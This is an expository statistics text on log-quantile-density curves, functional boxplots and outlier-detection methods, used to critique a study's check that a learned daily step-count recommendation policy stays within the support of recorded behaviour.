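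The choice of smoothing matters less with more data. Huber, Marcellino and Tornese (2024), in *The Distributional Effects of Economic Uncertainty*, tried different kernels and bandwidths and found no relevant differences, but they estimated each distribution from about 10,000 people, far more observations than ninety days provide. Under Petersen and Müller's assumptions, the typical error of the estimated density shrinks with the cube root of the number of observations, so halving it takes eight times as many days.

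A single bandwidth may also not suit every part of a distribution. *Data driven extreme value distribution estimation* (2026) describes data with a sharp spike near zero and a long tail. The spike needs a small bandwidth, which makes the estimated tail look like a staircase. Step counts could easily have this kind of distribution if someone barely moves on many days and takes a few long hikes. The usual remedy is to estimate the density on a transformed scale and convert it back.

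Bumps near the edge of the range cause another problem, because part of each bump extends past it, for example below zero steps. Huber and colleagues correct for this by reflecting the data at the boundaries, and Petersen and Müller by reweighting the bumps.

### Adding the same number of steps to every day

The main weakness of the LQD curve follows directly from its definition. Let $X$ be a person's daily steps and let $Y = X + c$, so that every day has $c$ more steps. Every quantile rises by $c$, and

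$$\psi_Y(t) = \log \frac{d}{dt}\big(Q_X(t) + c\big) = \log Q_X'(t) = \psi_X(t).$$

Adding any constant $c$ to every value leaves the slope of the quantile function, $Q'$, unchanged, whatever the shape of the distribution. Multiplying the spread by $b$ multiplies $Q'$ by $b$ and shifts the whole LQD curve by $\log b$. *The Shapes of Things to Come* (2016) gives both properties of $Q'$.

The table compares three normal distributions of daily steps.

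| Mean, standard deviation | $Q(0.1)$ | $Q(0.5)$ | $Q(0.9)$ | LQD at 0.1 | LQD at 0.5 | LQD at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000, 2,000 | 5,437 | 8,000 | 10,563 | 9.34 | 8.52 | 9.34 |
| 14,000, 2,000 | 11,437 | 14,000 | 16,563 | 9.34 | 8.52 | 9.34 |
| 8,000, 1,000 | 6,718 | 8,000 | 9,282 | 8.65 | 7.83 | 8.65 |

In the first two rows, the densities overlap by only about 13% and the quantile functions are 6,000 steps apart everywhere, but the LQD curves are identical. In the third row, halving the standard deviation lowers the LQD curve by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ throughout.

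If everyone in the records walked as in the first row and the policy told them all to walk as in the second, the LQD curves would match perfectly, even when comparing only people in similar states. A plan that kept the average at 8,000 but evened out the days would stand out much more. A check that uses only LQD curves can therefore miss a large change in how much people are told to walk, though it is sensitive to changes in how regularly they are told to walk.

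The log-quantile-density curve can detect some increases. Telling someone to walk 75% more each day also makes the differences between days 75% larger, which raises the curve by $\log 1.75 \approx 0.56$. But a plan with the old average and 75% more spread would raise it by the same amount, so the analyst can't tell from the curve which of the two the policy recommends.

This property helps when the aim is to find distributions with an unusual shape. Lei, Chen and Li (2021), in *Functional outlier detection for density-valued data*, use it this way and call the LQD curve "blind" to shifts. If 100 people each have one peak, all at different step counts, and one more person has two, the curves in a density plot overlap so much that the two-peaked person is hard to spot. In an LQD plot, the 100 people's curves lie close together if their distributions have similar spreads, and the spike in the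 other person's curve stands out. To catch shifts, Lei and colleagues check the medians separately.

Kokoszka and colleagues needed to recover densities whose ranges differed, so they stored one extra number with each LQD curve. This number can be the share of values below a fixed point or the value at a fixed percentile. The software described in R Documentation's *Log quantile density transform* stores the share of values below zero, which makes sense for financial returns. For step counts, the extra number could be the share of days below 10,000 steps, which is 84% for the first distribution in the table and 2% for the second. An analyst who plots LQD curves should also look at such a number, or plot the quantile functions instead.

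### What changes on a bounded range

The normal distributions so far were unbounded. If the analyst assumes that all step counts lie between 0 and 22,000, every quantile function must start at 0 and end at 22,000. Shifting a distribution within that range then changes its LQD curve somewhere, which is why the inversion formula can recover the location.

The change is confined to the extreme ends of the curves. If the first two distributions in the table are both truncated to the range 0 to 22,000 steps, then between $t = 0$ and $t = 0.01$ the quantile function rises from 0 to about 3,350 for the person who averages 8,000 steps and to about 9,350 for the person who averages 14,000. The whole difference of 6,000 steps therefore arises in that interval. From $t = 0.01$ to $t = 0.99$, the two LQD curves differ by less than 0.01.

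Ninety days of data contain, on average, less than one day in each of those end stretches, so the kernel and bandwidth mostly determine the curve's shape there. Analysts may also discard the ends. When Lei and colleagues look for unusual shapes, they compare (normalised) LQD curves only between 0.2 and 0.8 and between 0.4 and 0.6, partly to avoid edge effects. Discarding the ends removes nearly all the information about location.

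When the range is fixed, two LQD curves can also look different but represent the same recommendation. Adding a constant to an LQD curve doesn't change the distribution that the inversion formula returns, because the constant cancels in the division. For example, an algorithm that can choose any LQD curve might produce one that lies 0.69 below a recorded curve throughout. This curve inverts to the recorded distribution, even though the plot suggests half the spread. To narrow a distribution on a fixed range, the curve has to fall in the middle and rise at the ends.

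Analysts can make the curve more sensitive to location by adding a constant floor to the density. With a floor of size $\alpha$, the density becomes

$$f_\alpha(x) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \frac{\alpha}{22{,}000},$$

as if a fraction $\alpha$ of the days had step counts spread evenly over the whole range. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *LQD-RKHS-based distribution-to-distribution regression methodology*, introduced the floor for a numerical reason. Where a density is close to zero, the slope of the quantile function becomes enormous, and small errors in adding it up distort the recovered density. They recommend an $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.5, since a smaller floor doesn't solve the problem and a larger one blurs the features of the original distribution. After the modelling, they subtract the floor and rescale.

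The floor helps the LQD curves detect a difference in location because the position of the peak determines how many of the evenly spread days fall below it. With $\alpha = 0.2$, about 7% of all days are evenly spread days below 8,000 steps, while about 13% are evenly spread days below 14,000. This pushes the low part of the LQD curve further to the right for the person who walks more. At $t = 0.05$, the two curves have heights of 10.5 and 11.6, whereas both were at about 9.9 without the floor. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the gap at the same point is only 0.05.

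Lei and colleagues repeat the advice to use a floor of 0.2 to 0.5 for regression, but for outlier detection they recommend one between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-2}$, because a larger floor might make the LQD curves more variable. They illustrate the floor's effect with two bell curves on a range from 0 to 1, centred at 0.4 and 0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The two LQD curves are practically indistinguishable with a floor of $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-2}$, but clearly separate with a floor of 0.2 or 0.5.

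Checking whether a recommendation lies among the recorded ones is much closer to outlier detection than to regression, so an analyst who follows the advice for outliers will choose a small floor. The analyst will then still be unable to detect shifts, which is acceptable only if they also check the medians separately, as Lei and colleagues' own method does. A large floor is a poor substitute for that check because it makes up to half of each distribution artificial.

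### Putting a number on the difference

Instead of judging by eye, an analyst can calculate a distance between two distributions. The *Wasserstein distance* is the typical gap between their quantile functions:

$$d_W = \left[\int_0^1 \big(Q_1(t) - Q_2(t)\big)^2\,dt\right]^{1/2}.$$

The distance between quantile curves has the same units as the data, so a plan that adds 6,000 steps to every day is 6,000 steps away from the original. Petersen and colleagues note that the formula holds even for distributions that have no density, so the analyst can calculate the distance from the raw counts without choosing a bandwidth. But it is a root-mean-square average over all days, so adding 12,000 steps to only the busiest 1% of days gives a distance of 1,200, the same as adding 1,200 steps to every day.

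Another common measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. With $p$ as the recommended density and $q$ as the recorded one, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the plan from the recorded data is infinite if the plan puts any share of days where the recorded density is zero. This is a sensible warning about support, but the value is infinite whether the plan goes beyond the recorded range by 100 steps or by 10,000. Smoothing the recorded density with bell-shaped bumps makes the divergence finite, since the bumps never reach zero, but its size then depends heavily on the bandwidth $h$. At a distance $d$ from the nearest recorded count, the logarithm of the ratio of the plan's density to the recorded density is roughly $d^2/2h^2$, so halving $h$ makes it four times as large.

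The next table shows these measures for the earlier distributions. The recorded distribution has a mean of 8,000 steps and a standard deviation of 2,000.

| Measure | Plan adds 6,000 steps every day | Plan halves the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of densities | 13% | 68% |
| Wasserstein distance | 6,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 4.5 | 0.32 |
| Typical gap between LQD curves | 0 | 0.69 |

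The extra 6,000 steps are by far the bigger change on the first three measures but the smaller one on the LQD curves. Petersen and colleagues add that distances between LQD curves have no clear geometric meaning in terms of densities, so it is hard to say what a gap of 0.69 means in practice. Even a gap of 6,000 steps may be ordinary if the recorded distributions differ that much from one another, and one pair of curves can't show whether they do.

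## How a functional boxplot is built and which unusual curves it misses

A *functional boxplot* shows how much the recorded curves differ. It extends the ordinary boxplot, which displays the middle half of a set of numbers, to whole curves such as people's quantile functions or LQD curves. To check a policy, the analyst draws the boxplot of the recorded curves and looks at where the recommended curves fall on it.

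### Ranking curves from the centre outwards

Numbers have an obvious order, but curves often cross, so there is no smallest or largest one. Sun and Genton (2011), in *Functional Boxplots*, therefore rank curves by how central they are. Any two curves enclose a band, and the *band depth* of a curve is the share of these bands that contain the whole of it. This often produces ties, so the usual choice is the *modified band depth*, which also counts partial containment. For curves $y_1, \dots, y_n$ it is

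$$\mathrm{MBD}(y) = \binom{n}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} T_{ij}(y),$$

where $T_{ij}(y)$ is the share of the horizontal axis on which $y$ lies between $y_i$ and $y_j$. Touching the border counts as lying inside. The construction then goes as follows:

1. Calculate the modified band depth of every curve and rank the curves. The deepest is the median curve.
2. Take the deepest half, rounding up, and mark the lowest and highest of these curves at each point on the axis. The area in between is the *central region*.
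3. At each point, extend the central region by 1.5 times its height in both directions. The new limits are the *fences*.
4. Flag every curve that crosses a fence anywhere, however briefly, as a potential outlier.
5. Draw the lowest and highest values of the remaining curves at each point. These two lines are the *observed envelope*.

On the finished plot, only the median curve and the flagged curves are real observations. The other lines are usually made up of pieces of different people's curves.

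### An example with five flat curves

Suppose the records contain five flat curves, at heights 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each of the ten pairs of curves bounds a band. The curve at 3 lies within eight of the ten bands, so its depth is 0.8. The curves at 2 and 4 have a depth of 0.7, and those at 1 and 5 have 0.4. The deepest three are at 2, 3 and 4, so the central region runs from 2 to 4. Its height is 2, which puts the fences 3 units further out, at −1 and 7. No curve crosses them, and the observed envelope runs from 1 to 5.

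Now suppose the policy recommends a flat curve at height 6. It is inside the fences, so the boxplot doesn't flag it, but it is higher than anything in the records.

Another recommended curve starts at 1, rises steadily to 5 and falls back to 1. It never leaves the observed envelope, although nobody in the records behaved that way. Its modified band depth relative to the five recorded curves is 0.5, which makes it look more typical than the recorded curves at 1 and 5. Its original band depth is only 0.1, because one of the ten bands contains the whole curve.

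An LQD curve could rise and fall like this, but a quantile function can't, because it never decreases. The equivalent for quantile functions is a plan that copies the least active person's curve for the quieter half of the days and the most active person's curve for the busier half, a combination that nobody in the data has.

### Using the plot to check a policy

Whether the curve at height 6 passes depends on whether it is checked against the fences or the observed envelope. The fences are meant for finding unusual members of a sample and are designed to leave room beyond the data. The observed envelope is better for checking support, because any curve that goes outside it is, at some point on the axis, higher or lower than all the unflagged records. Readers also need to know which one a published plot shows, because Sun and Genton draw the observed envelope, whereas Nagy, Mrkvička and Elías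 (2024), in *Which depth to use to construct functional boxplots?*, draw the fences.

Under the stricter criterion, even a policy that copied past behaviour would produce some curves outside the envelope. At any given point on the axis, a new curve from the same population as $n$ recorded ones has a probability of $2/(n+1)$ of lying outside their full range. That is about 2% with 100 recorded curves and nearly 10% with 20, and the probability of leaving the range somewhere along the axis is higher. To estimate how many such curves to expect, the analyst can set aside some recorded curves and count how many leave the envelope of the rest.

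The observed envelope also omits any recorded curves that crossed a fence. People did behave this way, so these curves are precedents, though rare ones, and the plot should show them separately.

The analyst should build the plot from the recorded curves alone. Suppose the policy recommends a flat curve at height 9, well above the upper fence at 7, to three people. If the analyst adds these three curves to the five recorded ones and draws a single boxplot of all eight, the deepest four are the curves at 4 and 5 and two of the recommended ones. The central region then runs from 4 to 9 and the upper fence rises to 16.5, so the plot no longer flags the recommended curves as outliers. A learned policy can easily cause this because it may shift everyone's recommendation in the same direction.

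A functional boxplot can fail to flag a recommended curve that is far from every recorded one, because depth measures how central a curve is and there may be no recorded curves near the centre. In the earlier hospital example, half the doctors give 2 units of a drug and half give 8. If ten recorded curves are flat at slightly different heights around 2 and ten more around 8, a flat recommended curve at 5 lies between the two groups. Added to the other 20, it would have the greatest depth and become the median curve, even though no recorded dose is close to 5.

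A boxplot of everyone's curves also compares them without accounting for each person's state. But a plot restricted to people in similar states contains fewer curves, so its envelope is less reliable.

### How often the boxplot finds unusual curves

Statisticians distinguish *magnitude outliers*, which are unusually high or low somewhere, from *shape outliers*, which follow a different pattern without necessarily reaching unusual values. The curve at height 6 is a magnitude outlier, and the one that rises from 1 to 5 and falls again is a shape outlier.

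Sun and Genton tested their boxplot on 1,000 simulated data sets of 100 curves for each type of outlier. Each curve had a 10% chance of being an outlier. The ordinary curves varied around a rising line with a standard deviation of 1 at every point. When the outliers were 8 units too high or too low along the whole axis, the boxplot flagged 99.1% of them. It flagged 83.7% when the shift began at a random point and lasted to the end, but only 55.0% when it lasted for about 6% of the axis. Ranking the curves by the original band depth, and using the modified version only to break ties, raised the detection rate for these short shifts to 95%.

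False alarms were rare in these tests. The boxplot flagged at most 0.05% of the ordinary curves, and it flagged nothing in 93.2% of the data sets without outliers. But a shift of 8 standard deviations is very large. If people's typical daily step counts had a standard deviation of 2,000, the shift would be 16,000 steps a day.

In another test, the curves were waves, and the outliers had slightly larger coefficients than the rest, between 0.1 and 0.12 rather than between 0 and 0.1. The boxplot found none of them, though the small difference makes this failure less serious. Dai, Mrkvička and colleagues (2020) used nearly the same design in *Functional Outlier Detection and Taxonomy by Sequential Transformations* and point out that the two groups are practically one distribution.

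Huang and Sun (2018), in *Total Variation Depth for Functional Data*, offer a clearer test of shape outliers. They also simulated data sets of 100 curves with about 10% outliers, but with shifts of 6 units instead of 8. They compared the usual boxplot with three alternatives, explained in the following sections. The table gives the percentage of outliers each method found. Its last row gives the percentage of curves each method flagged when there were no outliers.

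| Type of outlier | Modified band depth | Extremal depth | Outliergram plus boxplot | Total variation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift along the whole axis | 99.2 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Shift from a random point on | 81.6 | 86.7 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| Short peak | 48.5 | 86.7 | 77.0 | 100.0 |
| Rougher, more variable curve | 83.2 | 81.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Wave displaced sideways | 46.0 | 36.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
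| Small, fast oscillation | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 99.7 |
| No outliers (false alarms) | 0.07 | 0.03 | 5.4 | 0.07 |

The usual functional boxplot missed nearly every small oscillation. Huang and Sun give two reasons for such failures. First, an oddly shaped curve may rank in the deepest half of the curves. Second, a curve that stays inside the fences is not flagged even if its depth is very low, because the last step in building the boxplot ignores depth.

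### Adjusting the factor of 1.5

The factor of 1.5 comes from the ordinary boxplot. With normally distributed numbers, it puts the fences about 2.7 standard deviations from the middle, so 0.7% of the numbers fall outside. Suppose people's quantile functions are parallel and differ only in level, with a standard deviation of 2,000 steps. A single number then describes each curve, and the upper fence lies about 5,400 steps above the median curve. A plan that raised a typical person's count by 5,000 steps every day would not cross that fence.

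The false-alarm rate depends on how strongly the values along a curve are correlated. Sun and Genton (2011), in *Adjusted functional boxplots for spatio-temporal data visualization and outlier detection*, simulated data sets of 100 curves without outliers. With weak correlation along each curve, 99.8% of the data sets had no false alarms, but with strong correlation only 74.5% had none. In the limiting case, the curves are flat and each has a 0.7% chance of crossing a fence, so about half of all data sets of 100 curves contain at least one false alarm. Correlation between neighbouring curves had the opposite effect, because it bunched the curves together and made the factor of 1.5 too large.

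Their remedy is to choose the factor by simulation. The analyst estimates the correlations from the data with a method that resists outliers, simulates many clean data sets with the same correlations, and picks the factor that gives no false alarm in 99.3% of them. In one setting this gave a factor of 1.0, which raised the share of short peaks detected from 34.3% to 75.0%. In another it gave 2.2. When the outliers were shifted along the whole axis, this larger factor cut the share of ordinary curves wrongly flagged from 0.14% to 0.01%, and the boxplot still found every outlier.

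For the five flat curves, a factor of 1.0 would put the upper fence at 6, and a factor of 2.2 would put it at 8.4. A recommended curve at 7.5 would fail with the first factor and pass with the second, though the records contain nothing above 5. Adjusting the factor controls how often ordinary curves raise a false alarm, but it doesn't make the fence match the range of the data.

### When one spike widens the fences

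Nagy and colleagues object to the modified band depth. It is an *integrated depth*, which averages a curve's centrality over the whole axis, whereas the boxplot flags a curve if it crosses a fence at even one point. A curve with one extreme spike can therefore have a high depth and end up in the deepest half, so that the central region has to include the spike.

For example, suppose nine flat curves sit at heights 1 to 9, and the one at 5 jumps to 30 for 2% of the axis. That curve is still the deepest. Away from the spike, the central region runs from 3 to 7 and the upper fence is at 13. At the spike, the region runs from 3 to 30 and the upper fence is at 70.5, so a recommended curve could reach 70 there without counting as an outlier. This is a particular risk with LQD curves, which spike wherever a person's step counts have a gap.

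Nagy and colleagues show the same effect in a simulated sample of 120 curves. Ten were far from the other curves over a short stretch, and another ten were moderately far from them along the whole axis. The boxplot based on modified band depth flagged none of these 20. The ten that differed along the whole axis had the lowest depths in the sample, but they lay entirely inside the central region because the other ten had widened it so much.

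They also prove that more data does not solve the problem. Adding a spike of any height to the median curve hardly changes its average depth if the spike is narrow enough, so the curve still belongs to the deepest half of the population. Because the spike can be at any point, the theoretical central region is unbounded everywhere. In a finite sample, the region keeps growing as more curves are added, provided the curves are rough enough to contain spikes.

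Their alternative is an *infimal depth*, which uses a curve's lowest depth at any point instead of its average. A boxplot needs any curve less deep than every curve in the central region to leave that region somewhere. Nagy and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only infimal depths have this property. Infimal depths often produce ties, so they recommend adding a rule to break them. One such rule gives the same ranking as the *extremal depth* that Narisetty and Nair (2015) proposed in *Extremal Depth for Functional Data and Applications*. It compares two curves by the share of the axis on which each is at the lowest depth level, then at the next lowest if they are tied, and so on.

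In the example with nine curves, extremal depth ranks the curve with the spike near the bottom. The central region runs from 3 to 8 along the whole axis, and the upper fence stays at 15.5.

The next table shows how the two approaches behaved on outlier-free data simulated by Nagy and colleagues. Their integrated depth is closely related to the modified band depth.

| | Rough curves, 50 | Rough curves, 5,000 | Smooth curves, 50 | Smooth curves, 5,000 |
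|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves inside the central region, integrated depth | 51% | 94% | 50% | 52% |
| Curves inside the central region, extremal depth | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average height of the region, integrated depth | 3.2 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Average height of the region, extremal depth | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

With 5,000 rough curves, the region meant to contain the middle half contained 94% of them. The two depths differ much less for smooth curves, so the objection matters less for a plot of smooth quantile functions than for one of jagged LQD curves. The problem grows with the number of curves, so it is most serious in large datasets, which otherwise make a check more reliable.

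Extremal depth has limits too. In Narisetty and Nair's own simulations, it found 84% of short peaks and the modified band depth found 46%, but on the other types of outlier the two differed by at most about 3 percentage points. They note that it penalises a curve that is unusual over a short interval even if the curve is representative everywhere else, so other measures may be better for describing overall behaviour. In Huang and Sun's comparison, it did slightly worse than the modified band depth on waves shifted sideways and found almost none of the small oscillations. Nagy and colleagues themselves recommend combining it with other methods to find unusual shapes.

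### Finding unusual shapes

*Shape Outlier Detection and Visualization for Functional Data* (Arribas-Gil and Romo, 2013) proposes a second plot, the *outliergram*. It plots each curve's modified band depth against $m$, the average share of curves that lie at or above that curve. In a large sample, the depth can't exceed about $2m(1-m)$. A curve reaches this limit if it keeps the same rank along the whole axis, and falls short of it if its rank keeps changing. The outliergram applies the ordinary boxplot rule to these shortfalls.

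The outliergram catches the curve that rises from 1 to 5 and falls back to 1. Added to the five flat curves, this curve has a depth of 0.67, which is 0.083 below the exact limit of 0.75 for six curves. That shortfall is five times as large as any other curve's. To use the outliergram on a policy, the analyst should add the recommended curves one at a time, for the same reason as before.

Arribas-Gil and Romo compared the methods on three kinds of shape outlier, with 400 data sets of 100 curves for each. When 10% of the curves were outliers, the functional boxplot found 13% to 17% of them. Adjusting its factor raised this to between 55% and 66%, while the outliergram found at least 98%. However, the outliergram also flagged about 5% of the curves in data sets without outliers. Adjusting its threshold by simulation reduced this to about 1%, and it still found at least 92% of the outliers. When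 outliers made up 20% of the data, the outliergram's detection rate for one kind fell to 37%.

Dai and colleagues instead transform the curves so that an unusual shape becomes an unusual height. For instance, they subtract each curve's mean or plot the differences between neighbouring points, and then draw an ordinary functional boxplot. In their simulations, with five outliers in each data set, using the transformed curves alongside the originals raised the detection rate from 16% to 89% for short peaks, from 3% to 100% for curves that were rougher than the rest, and from zero to 80% for curves with an unusual slope. In the unusual-slope case, the false-alarm rate also rose, from 5% to 16%.

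The LQD curve, which does not show shifts, is a transformation of this kind. Dai and colleagues always start with a boxplot of the original curves, which for step counts would be the quantile functions.

Huang and Sun's method, which did best in their comparison, checks whether a curve's position relative to the others at one point predicts its position at the next. It doesn't for curves that oscillate quickly, so the method removes them before drawing the functional boxplot, which also keeps their spikes out of the central region. This is a different way to address the problem that Nagy and colleagues raise, because the ranking can still use an average.

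More recent studies also find that average depth is unreliable for unusual shapes. *Projection depth for functional data* (2025) describes a test with 500 ordinary curves and 50 shape outliers, in which an integrated depth much like the modified band depth "completely fails" and ranks the outliers as very deep. In simulations with several curves per observation, *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) found that distance-based methods were much better than depth-based ones at detecting isolated deviations and unusual correlations.

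*Conformal* methods can also give distance-based checks a known false-alarm rate. These methods, such as the one in *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025), score how unusual a new curve is compared with reference curves, then compare this score with the scores of recorded curves the analyst has set aside. For example, if a recommended curve is flagged only when it scores higher than all of 99 set-aside curves, a curve from the same population has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being flagged.

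The choice of score determines what such a check can detect. The distance to the nearest recorded curve can reveal an empty centre. The recommended curve at 5, between the groups around 2 and 8, is nearly 3 units from the nearest recorded curve, while each recorded curve has a neighbour only a fraction of a unit away.

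## A study of step-count prescriptions that used a functional boxplot

Lin and colleagues used a functional boxplot to check the step-count policy they had learned from the All of Us records. Every recommendation fell within the range of the recorded curves, so they concluded that the policy is within the empirical support of the recorded behaviour. How far that conclusion holds depends on the data, the reward and the kinds of curve the policy can produce.

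### Data and reward

The study covers 205 people with 3 to 11 repeated measurements each, or about 600 to 2,300 measurements in total. Lin and colleagues removed daily step counts above 22,300, estimated a density for each 90-day period and converted it to an LQD curve. They used this curve as the action. The state is the six variables listed earlier, including body mass index (BMI).

The reward for a period with an average of $\mu$ steps a day is

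$$R = 1 - \tanh\!\left(\text{risk} + 0.002\left(\frac{\mu}{1000}\right)^2\right).$$

The function $\tanh$ rises from 0 towards 1, so the reward stays between 0 and 1. The risk is the sum of four scores, one for each measurement that walking might change.

| Measurement | Range with a score of 0 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| BMI | 24 to 30 | 0.42, for 18.5 to 22 |
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 70 to 140 | 0.37, for 200 or more |
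| Systolic pressure | 120 to 170 | 0.15, for below 110 |
| Diastolic pressure | below 80 | 0.16, for 90 or more |

Some of these scores are odd for a general walking programme. A BMI of 21 carries a larger penalty than a glucose level of 200, a BMI of 31 carries a penalty of only 0.03, and a systolic pressure of 165 carries none. Lin and colleagues adapted the scores from a mortality model for older adults with diabetes, among whom low weight and low blood pressure are often signs of illness. The scores may not suit a healthy 40-year-old, and comparing recommended actions with recorded ones would not reveal this.

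The second term is the penalty on extreme step counts. For someone with a risk of zero, the reward is 0.86 at 8,315 steps a day, 0.80 at 10,000 and 0.34 at 20,000. Walking more therefore always lowers the reward in the same period. More steps can raise the total reward only by improving the person's measurements in later periods. The value model estimates this later benefit, so this is the part that needs support in the records.

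### A policy with 36 coefficients

The algorithm starts with a value model that predicts zero everywhere, then repeats three steps:

1. It calculates a new target for each record as fitted Q-evaluation does, using the current policy and a discount factor of 0.8.
2. It refits the value model to these targets with kernel ridge regression, which predicts the value of a state and action from records of similar states and actions.
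3. It adjusts the policy to raise the average estimated value over all the next states in the records, minus a penalty for curves that bend a lot.

The discount factor of 0.8 corresponds to a horizon of about five periods, the median in the data.

The policy has a simple form. For a person with state variables $s_1, \dots, s_6$, the recommended LQD curve is

$$\pi(s)(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{6} s_j\, b_j(t),$$

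where each $b_j$ is a smooth curve, a cubic spline with two interior knots. Six coefficients describe a spline of this kind, so the whole policy has 36.

Lin and colleagues chose this design partly to avoid the overestimation that comes from taking the highest value over all actions. It should help, because an algorithm with 36 coefficients can't pick a separate overestimated action for every person. But step 3 still searches for curves with high estimated values, and the algorithm has no term that keeps recommendations close to recorded behaviour. The kernel may happen to discourage recommendations far from the data. With a Gaussian kernel, for example, estimates there shrink towards zero, which is a poor value when every reward is positive. Other kernels don't have this property.

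In simulations modelled on the All of Us data, the algorithm consistently found better policies than established methods that reduce the action to a single number. Lin and colleagues' version of fitted Q-evaluation for curves also estimated a given policy's value accurately. Both results are evidence for treating the action as a curve, but they don't show whether the policy learned from the real data is well supported.

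### The check

After training, Lin and colleagues calculated the policy's recommendation at every decision time in the data from the person's state at that time. They used one functional boxplot to compare these recommendations with the LQD curves that people actually produced over the 90 days after each decision. All the recommended curves lay within the non-outlying range of the recorded curves, and most lay inside the central region.

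Lin and colleagues' term "non-outlying range" could mean either the fences or the narrower observed envelope. They cite Sun and Genton's original boxplot, which suggests the envelope and the modified band depth, but they don't name the depth. In describing the transformation, they don't give the interval on which they estimated the densities, the bandwidth, or any floor added to the densities. The supplement's table of contents lists summary statistics, algorithm details, tuning, simulations and subgroup counts, but no section on the check. The availability statement covers the data, which researchers can get under an agreement, but not code.

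These details matter because, as the earlier examples showed, a spike in a single recorded curve can widen the fences, and the floor determines how well LQD curves reveal differences in location. There is also less evidence than the number of curves suggests, because one participant can contribute up to 11 curves and a person's habits probably change little from one period to the next.

### Recommendations in steps

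Lin and colleagues converted the curves to quantile functions to present the results. The recommended 90-day averages centre on about 10,000 steps a day, compared with an observed mean of 8,315. Most of the increase falls on people's busier days. The next table gives what Lin and colleagues call the high-activity threshold, the number of steps that the average curve exceeds on the busiest third of days.

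| Subgroup | Recorded | Recommended | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| High glucose | 7,597 | 11,861 | 4,264 |
| Normal BMI | 10,680 | 11,497 | 817 |
| Overweight | 9,453 | 12,466 | 3,013 |
| Obese | 8,701 | 13,853 | 5,152 |
| Normal blood pressure | 9,899 | 12,893 | 2,994 |

On the least active third of days, the policy recommends significant changes for only three subgroups. It recommends that obese participants walk more on those days too, and that participants with a normal BMI or normal blood pressure walk less.

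Lin and colleagues describe the recommended pattern as more consistent over time because the recommended 90-day averages vary less than the recorded ones. But that comparison pools different people as well as different periods, so a policy that gave everyone a similar target would produce the same result. The recommended pattern is often less regular from day to day. In the high-glucose group, the gap between the 33rd and 67th percentiles is 2,126 steps in the recorded data and 5,232 in the recommendations. In the normal-BMI group, the gap is 2,808 steps in the recorded data and 5,540 in the recommendations.

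*Association of step counts over time with the risk of chronic disease*, a larger study from the same research programme, followed 6,042 Fitbit wearers, of whom 84% were white and 71% had a college degree. Three-quarters of them averaged fewer than about 9,830 steps a day, so an average of 10,000 is fairly high even in this group, though not rare. The risk of diabetes and hypertension stopped falling above 8,000 to 9,000 steps, while the risk of obesity kept falling. These results give mixed support for a target of 10,000, because the reward depends on glucose and blood pressure as well as weight.

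### Interval-wise testing

Lin and colleagues used interval-wise testing to find out which parts of the quantile curves differed. *Interval-wise testing for functional data* (Pini and Vantini, 2015) developed this method to compare the mean curves of two groups. For any interval of the horizontal axis, the test statistic is the average squared gap between the two mean curves. The analyst shuffles the curves between the groups many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a larger statistic than the original groups did.

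The method runs this test on every interval and on everything outside each interval. Each point gets an *adjusted p-value*, the highest p-value of any tested set that contains it. The method selects the points where this value is at most 0.05. In a comparison of Canadian weather stations, for instance, Pini and Vantini found that Arctic and continental temperatures differed from 2 February to 15 December, but not in midwinter.

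If the two means are equal throughout an interval, the method has at most a 5% chance of wrongly selecting the whole interval. This is because the adjusted p-value at every point in the interval is at least as high as the interval's own p-value, so the method can select the whole interval only if the test of that interval rejects. The guarantee doesn't cover wrongly selecting part of the interval.

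Pini and Vantini assume two independent samples in their test. In the step-count study, the recommended and recorded curves belong to the same people, who appear repeatedly. Paired testing is off by default in the R documentation published by permaverse, and Lin and colleagues don't mention whether they switched it on. Pairing alone wouldn't account for the repeated periods, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The test also treats the recommendations as observations, although they all come from one fitted policy that would have been different with other participants. Lin and colleagues ran the test in 15 overlapping subgroups, with a 5% threshold in each.

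Park and Han (2025), in *Robust domain selection for functional data via interval-wise testing and effect size*, warn that a statistically significant difference can be too small to matter in practice, and they add a map of effect sizes. Small effects are less of a concern here because several of the differences are thousands of steps a day.

These differences don't contradict the conclusion about support. The test compares average curves, whereas support depends on whether anyone did what the policy recommends. Suppose 400 people average 8,000 steps with a standard deviation of 2,000, and a policy recommends 10,000 to all of them. The means differ by 20 standard errors, but about 63 of the 400 people already walk more than 10,000 steps. A test can also find no difference where support is missing. In the earlier hospital example, recommending 5 units to everyone would leave the average dose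 unchanged, although nobody gave that dose.

### Why the boxplot is weak evidence of support

The boxplot is a marginal comparison, so it can't show whether people in a similar state ever followed the recommended pattern. The average recommendation for obese participants is to walk more than 13,853 steps on a third of days. This pattern could fall inside the envelope because leaner participants walk that much. Lin and colleagues don't report how many obese participants came close to the recommended pattern.

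LQD curves also show only part of the change, because adding the same number of steps to every day hardly affects them. For obese participants, the recommended increase ranges from about 2,000 steps on quieter days to about 5,000 on busier ones. The 2,000 steps added to every day barely show up, so the boxplot mostly tests the further increase of up to about 3,000 on busier days, which makes daily step counts more unequal.

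Converting the recommended curves back to steps raises a further problem, because the average can depend on the extreme ends of the curve. If step counts can range from 0 to 22,300, any LQD curve with the same height at $t$ and $1-t$ for every $t$ converts to a distribution with an average of exactly 11,150, half of the maximum. A bell curve with a mean of 8,000 and a standard deviation of 2,000 has an almost perfectly symmetric LQD curve, and only the extreme ends of that curve show that the mean is 8,000.

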